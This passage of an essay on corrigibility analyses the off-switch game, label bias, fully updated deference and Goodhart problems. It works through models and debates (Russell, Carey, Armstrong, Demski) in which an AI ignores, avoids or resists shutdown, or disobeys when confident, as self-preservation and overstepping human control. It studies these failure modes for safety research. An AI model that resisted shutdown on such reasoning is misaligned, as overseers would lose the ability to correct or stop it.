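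*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice, and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks, Alice will approve 60% of the time, and the hotel will then be worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 18. If the range is −10 to 90 instead, Rob is 90% sure that Alice wants the hotel, but asking is still slightly better, at 40.5 compared with 40 for booking.

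If the robot's belief is a bell curve with a positive mean μ and a standard deviation s, the formula becomes

gain = s × φ(μ/s) − μ × Φ(−μ/s),

where φ is the height of the standard bell curve and Φ is the area to the left of a point. The table gives the gain for a mean of 1. The last column is for a person who sometimes makes mistakes and allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−2u)). Such a person would reject an action worth 1 about 12% of the time.

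| Robot's standard deviation | Gain, person always right | Gain, person sometimes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.083 | 0.00 |
| 0.5 | 0.004 | −0.10 |
| 0.1 | 7 × 10⁻²⁶ | −0.12 |

At a standard deviation of 0.1, the robot gains so little from deferring to a person who is always right that even a moment's delay would outweigh the gain. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a confident robot expects to do better by bypassing the switch.

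A communication error has a similar effect. In the second hotel example, suppose Rob mishears Alice's answer with probability ε, taking yes for no or no for yes. Asking is then worth 40.5 − 41ε, so it is better than booking only if ε is below about 1.2%.

Ignoring the person can be the right decision. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool should not offer the toddler an off switch. The car's confidence has to be justified, however. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) defines the goal relative to circumstances because people may want different shutdown behavior in different situations.

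### What biased labels do to deference

Biased labels can make a system confident without justification. Suppose the system can give either the answer whose true value is 2 but whose labels average 3.5, or a safe answer known to be worth 3. The true value of u, the first answer's value minus the safe answer's, is −1, but the estimate from the labels is about +0.5. A person who knew the true values would reject the first answer and avoid losing one point.

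| Labels | System's belief about u (mean and standard deviation) | Gain from deferring, as the system calculates it | Actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.37, 0.98 | 0.24 | 1 |
| 100 | 0.49, 0.20 | 0.0004 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.50, 0.02 | less than 10⁻¹⁴⁰ | 1 |

More labels remove the system's reason to defer, even though it is still wrong. Overruling it also wouldn't change its beliefs much, because after 10,000 labels it assigns a probability of less than 10⁻¹³⁰ to u being negative. If its model allows even a one-in-a-million chance of someone pressing the switch by accident, it will conclude that the press was an accident.

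Developers can't fix this by making the system as uncertain as possible. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot produced the most value when its variance matched that of the correct posterior. Extra uncertainty made it defer more but accomplish less, and the loss was greater when it had more actions to choose from.

Modeling the label bias works better. With the earlier N(0, 1) prior on b, even unlimited labels provide only as much information about V as four unbiased ones, so the calculated gain from deferring never falls below about 0.24. In this example, the agent's uncertainty about L disappears as labels accumulate, but it remains uncertain about V and so still has a reason to defer.

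The person at the switch also has to judge answers more accurately than the labelers. Someone who shares their bias would consider the answer worth 3.5 and approve it. In Wen and colleagues' experiment, evaluators approved most of the wrong answers after RLHF, so they would have offered little protection as operators of an off switch. An operator who sees the consequences of an action, and not just a persuasive case for it, has a better chance of judging it correctly.

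### Mistaken models of the person

In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017), Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied a robot that infers what a person wants from a series of orders. They proved that if the robot's model is correct, acting on its inferences is at least as good on average as always obeying. It is strictly better if the person sometimes gives bad orders, but the robot must sometimes disobey to gain this advantage.

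They then simulated robots with incorrect models. In the basic setup, the person's preferences depended on ten features of each action. Robots that also considered irrelevant features obeyed more often than they would have with the correct model, and still did better than a fully obedient robot. Robots that were missing some features obeyed less often than they should have, and could do worse than a fully obedient robot. Such a robot may mistake a sensible order for an error when the reason for the order depends on a missing feature.

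The proposed safeguard uses an estimation method with which a robot nearly always follows a person's first order if its model is right. The robot obeys for an initial period and checks how often its estimate from a single order would have led it to follow that order. If this happens too rarely, its model is probably missing features, so it keeps obeying. With an initial period of ten orders, the safeguard helped the robots whose models were missing features and did not hurt the others.

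This test detects orders that the model cannot explain. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an error that a similar test would miss. A robot treats two different actions as the same one. The person always chooses the better action, so the robot predicts the choices perfectly, passes the test, and then always performs the worse action. If the better action was shutting down, the robot would ignore shutdown orders forever. A model that interprets a label bias as a preference would also pass.

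Carey's main example is a robot that is uncertain about the wrong possibilities. A parameter θ is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An action is worth 2 if θ is 0 and −50 if θ is 1, while a safe alternative is worth 1. One robot in ten has a sign error in its code, so it believes that the action is worth 2 or 54. Both values are higher than the safe alternative's, so the faulty robot takes the action whatever it believes about θ and whatever the person tells it to do.

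This robot loses 50 points in 5% of games, an average loss of 2.5 points per game. A working robot earns at most 2 points, so the person would be better off not using the robot. Adding a shutdown command changes nothing, because the faulty robot ignores it. Hard-coding the robot to obey the command makes the game worth 0.9 points on average, but a faulty robot will avoid the situations in which the command works if it can.

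Carey concludes that shutdown should depend on a small module that developers can verify, not on every part of the robot's prior and reward function being correct. This seems right for label bias too, because a developer who forgot to include b in the model would also have forgotten to make the system uncertain about it.

### Fully updated deference

Researchers call a system corrigible if it allows people to correct it or shut it down. MIRI, Yudkowsky's organization, argues that uncertainty about human preferences won't make a sufficiently capable AI corrigible, because the AI could resolve the uncertainty and then stop deferring to people. MIRI calls this the problem of fully updated deference.

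The Astral Codex Ten post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains the argument with an AI that considers it equally likely that people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. When it starts making blue paperclips, a programmer tries to switch it off, so the AI rules out blue paperclips.

Suppose that following the correct theory is worth 1 and following a wrong one is worth 0. If the AI guesses between the two remaining theories, the expected value is 0.5. If it lets itself be shut down, people will pursue what they want themselves, perhaps less efficiently. The AI prefers shutdown to guessing if it expects their efforts to be worth 0.6. With thousands of theories left, guessing would be worth almost nothing, so the AI would prefer shutdown even more strongly.

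But the AI could stay on, find out which theory is correct, and then follow it. This is worth 1 minus the value lost in finding out, so it is better than shutdown unless that loss is more than 0.4. The AI's uncertainty gives it a reason to learn from people, but not necessarily to let them shut it down. If it can foresee that it will learn enough later, it has a reason to resist shutdown now.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention a version of this problem as a limitation of their model, in which the robot's only source of information is the person at the switch. They note that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs and then decide.

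This is dangerous if people want neither paperclips nor staples, because the AI would learn their favorite color and still fill the universe with one or the other. A system that assumes labels are unbiased has the same problem, since all its learning leads it to L.

In the post's debate with Yudkowsky, Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, replies that continuing to observe is also an action, which the AI should propose to people unless it is certain they would allow it. He adds that if observing is guaranteed to be harmless, there is nothing to worry about. He also objects that the paperclip example requires a prior that gives zero probability to everything people really want. Even if the prior excluded the true objective, he argues, it might include one that delivers 99.9% of the value, and that outcome would probably be far better than people could achieve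 unaided.

Yudkowsky answers that the AI will stop asking when more information is no longer worth the effort of getting it, which can happen long before it is certain. He expects any learning rule we currently know how to write to end up so far from human values that maximizing the result would destroy everything of value. Astral Codex Ten doesn't take a side, but says the disagreement depends on whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that nobody can correct.

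This can happen even if the prior gives the true value some probability. In the labeling example, the analyst's broad prior allowed for the true value, but the posterior ruled it out. Yudkowsky's prediction of total loss still needs a further argument. By the earlier 2ε bound, errors that are small for every option cause only a small loss, as in Russell's 99.9% case. The outcome is much worse if a few options are hugely overrated and the AI can find them.

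If the AI's final target is V, it may still refuse to shut down, but it will be pursuing what people want. Yudkowsky accepts that a perfect learning rule would produce an AI that could safely act on its own, though people still couldn't switch it off. Deference matters because developers can't be sure they have the right target.

### Disobedience with the right target

An AI that shares the person's objective can also have good reasons to bypass the switch. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a person wants an AI to delete some files. The person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows which version the deletion code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

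| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the person should approve only on version 2.0, which gives an average payoff of 1. Even though the person is perfectly rational, both do better if the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, which gives an average payoff of 1.75.

Garber and colleagues prove that two obvious remedies, giving the person more information or giving the AI less, can make the AI defer less often. *Human Control* (2023) proves that, under four conditions, an assistance-game agent will shut down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests an unnecessary shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed.

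Neth adds that an AI may not always want to learn what people prefer. The theorem that free information never hurts on average assumes that an agent maximizes expected utility and is certain that it will update by Bayes' rule. An agent that gives extra weight to bad outcomes may reject information that could mislead it. Exact Bayesian updating is also computationally intractable in general, so a realistic agent should have some doubt that it will update correctly. Both problems can arise even if the agent has the right objective.

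### Averaging over possible objectives

When the switch isn't enough, the system's own choices have to be safe. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a reliable guide to a goal once someone optimizes it. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Defeating Goodhart and the "closest unblocked strategy" problem* that an AI can avoid the resulting harm if developers give it their best guess at the objective and an honest account of how that guess might be wrong.

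Armstrong illustrates this with a robot that crosses a grid, losing 1 point per turn and 100 points if it runs over a baby. If those are the only penalties, it avoids the baby but crushes some vases that people also valued. Suppose the robot instead treats the baby as one example of things people care about, and estimates that one in six unfamiliar objects is worth 10 points. It then expects to lose 1.67 points for crushing an unfamiliar object, so it will take a one-turn detour to avoid one, but not a two-turn detour.

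People may underestimate how many things they value. In the example, they first say they value one object in twelve, then one in nine, then one in six, and each time the robot's mistakes show that the figure was too low. A robot that notices this pattern can raise its estimate directly to one in three. The penalty for an unknown object is then 3.33 points, which makes a two-turn detour worthwhile.

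*AISC team report*, from the 2023 AI Safety Camp, gives a more formal argument. Suppose ten options have true values with a standard deviation of 1, and measuring each option adds an independent error of the same size. Each measurement is right on average, but the highest of the ten has probably benefited from a lucky error. The highest measurement averages 2.18, while that option's true value averages 1.09. A Bayesian who knows the size of the errors halves each measurement and correctly expects 1.09.

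The argument requires the agent to have correct beliefs about the measurement errors. A Bayesian who thinks the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 will multiply each measurement by 0.8 and expect 1.74. This agent would turn down a sure 1.5 and get about 1.09. *AISC team report* calls this a second-level Goodhart's law, because the agent is optimizing a flawed estimate of the correct posterior mean.

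### Can averaging sacrifice the true objective?

Abram Demski, a researcher in agent foundations, replied to Armstrong in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. Demski starts from the premise that averaging several flawed objectives produces another flawed objective. The average may withstand more optimization than any one of them, but it's unclear why it should withstand an unlimited amount.

One of Demski's concerns is that the true objective may not be among the candidates, so learning may not lead to it. Beliefs may not even settle as evidence accumulates. This objection is about the posterior's target, and it applies to both Carey's faulty robot and an analyst who leaves out label bias.

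Bayesian estimates can also be miscalibrated. Suppose the options that an AI rates above 0.99 are worth 0.5 on average. A calibrated learner would lower its ratings of such options, but a Bayesian whose candidates cannot represent this pattern may keep overrating them. Correcting the ratings requires gold labels or outcomes, because ordinary labels would only calibrate them to L. Even with good evidence, the AI could still overrate extreme options that it has rarely encountered.

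Demski's other main objection applies even if the true objective is among the candidates. Suppose the AI gives the true objective a probability of 0.4, and a plan that scores 0 on it scores 1 on all the others. That plan's expected score is 0.6. A plan that scores 1 on the true objective and 0 on the others has an expected score of only 0.4, so the AI chooses the first plan and sacrifices the true objective completely. The AI is guaranteed not to do this only if it gives the true objective a probability above one half.

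Asking people further questions might raise that probability, but at some point the drawbacks of asking more would outweigh the benefits. The AI would then optimize whatever mixture remained. If the probabilities are right, this is still the best choice on average, but the outcome can be disastrous.

Candidate objectives that fit the same evidence should overlap, which makes it harder to satisfy some and completely fail others. Demski considers this promising but insufficient, because the candidates agree mostly about familiar plans, and hard optimization tends to find unfamiliar ones. If the evidence consists of biased labels, the candidates may also share mistakes.

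Demski is more hopeful about quantilization, in which an AI picks at random from the best-scoring fraction of an ordinary set of actions. In the earlier example with convincing fakes, a system that picked the highest-rated of 10,000 answers almost always chose a fake. If it picked at random from the top 1% instead, it would choose a fake about a tenth of the time, and the average true value of its choices would be about 2.2. This protects against errors the AI's posterior leaves out, provided the ordinary actions are mostly safe.

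### Diminishing returns and missing variables

In the comments on Demski's post, Armstrong replies that the one-half threshold applies only if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. If losing something important sharply lowers the objective's value, the AI will avoid giving it up entirely.

A simple calculation supports this. Suppose the AI divides a fixed budget between the true objective, which has a probability of 0.4, and one rival. If the value of each is linear in its share of the budget, the rival gets everything. If the value of each is the square root of its share, the true objective gets 31% of the budget and achieves 55% of its maximum value. But the AI has to know that both objectives have diminishing returns. If the rival is linear and only the true objective has diminishing returns, the true objective gets 11% of the budget and achieves a third of its maximum value.

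Demski agrees that another assumption is needed but is reluctant to make one about resources. Another option is to multiply the candidates' scores, each raised to the power of its probability, instead of averaging them. A plan that scores 0 on any candidate then scores 0 overall. Multiplying would rule out the sacrifice, though Demski expects it to have other problems.

Armstrong's later post, *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, compares averaging the candidates' scores with a more cautious rule, maximizing the lowest score. Suppose 10 of 100 variables are essential, but the AI doesn't know which. Letting any one of the 100 fail then has a 10% chance of being catastrophic. An averaging AI might take this risk for a large enough benefit, while an AI following the cautious rule never would. But if one variable has already failed, the cautious AI would sacrifice almost anything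 for a tiny chance of restoring it. Armstrong argues that any good reason for caution is information about trade-offs, which developers can include in the average.

The post concedes that Goodhart problems will remain if the candidates omit a variable that matters. If every candidate is a function of economic output and human survival, no average of them will include happiness. The reward models that scored news summaries only on factual consistency were a small example of this problem.

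### Is there a true objective?

So far, V has been a definite quantity that someone could in principle measure. Demski doubts that a single true utility function captures what people want. Astral Codex Ten raises the same doubt with an example. Its author spent a day writing and rewriting an article while frowning and cursing at the keyboard, and this behavior presumably doesn't show a preference for spending the day that way. People also want different things at different times, and may want something without wanting its consequences.

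Armstrong answers, again in the comments on Demski's post, by defining the target as the output of a procedure. The procedure interprets observations of people using normative assumptions about how behavior reveals preferences. The correct objective is then among the candidates by definition, if the set of candidates is large enough. Demski replies that such a large set may be impractical, and would prefer methods that don't assume the truth is among the candidates.

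Russell also argues in the debate with Yudkowsky that writing down a method that provably finds the square root of a trillion-digit number is real progress, even though nobody can work out the root in their head. Yudkowsky agrees that a rule for learning human preferences is probably much simpler than the preferences themselves. The analogy is weaker for checking the result, because squaring the answer shows whether a square root is correct, but there is no equally simple test for a description of what people want.

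Armstrong also suggests that part of what looks like uncertainty is fuzziness that would remain even if the AI knew everything about the universe and human brains. Wei Dai, a commenter on that post, objects that an AI with a permanently fuzzy objective could waste enormous resources on things people don't value. Armstrong considers such waste acceptable for the sake of avoiding disaster, especially if human values have diminishing returns.

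For many questions, the choice of procedure hardly matters. A false claim about a capital city is false whether V is a user's considered opinion or an expert's verdict, so label bias is an error in either case. But two reasonable procedures may give different answers about, for example, how an AI should balance honesty against kindness, and the same labels would then have a different bias under each. More evidence could show each procedure's answer, but the designers would still have to choose between the procedures.
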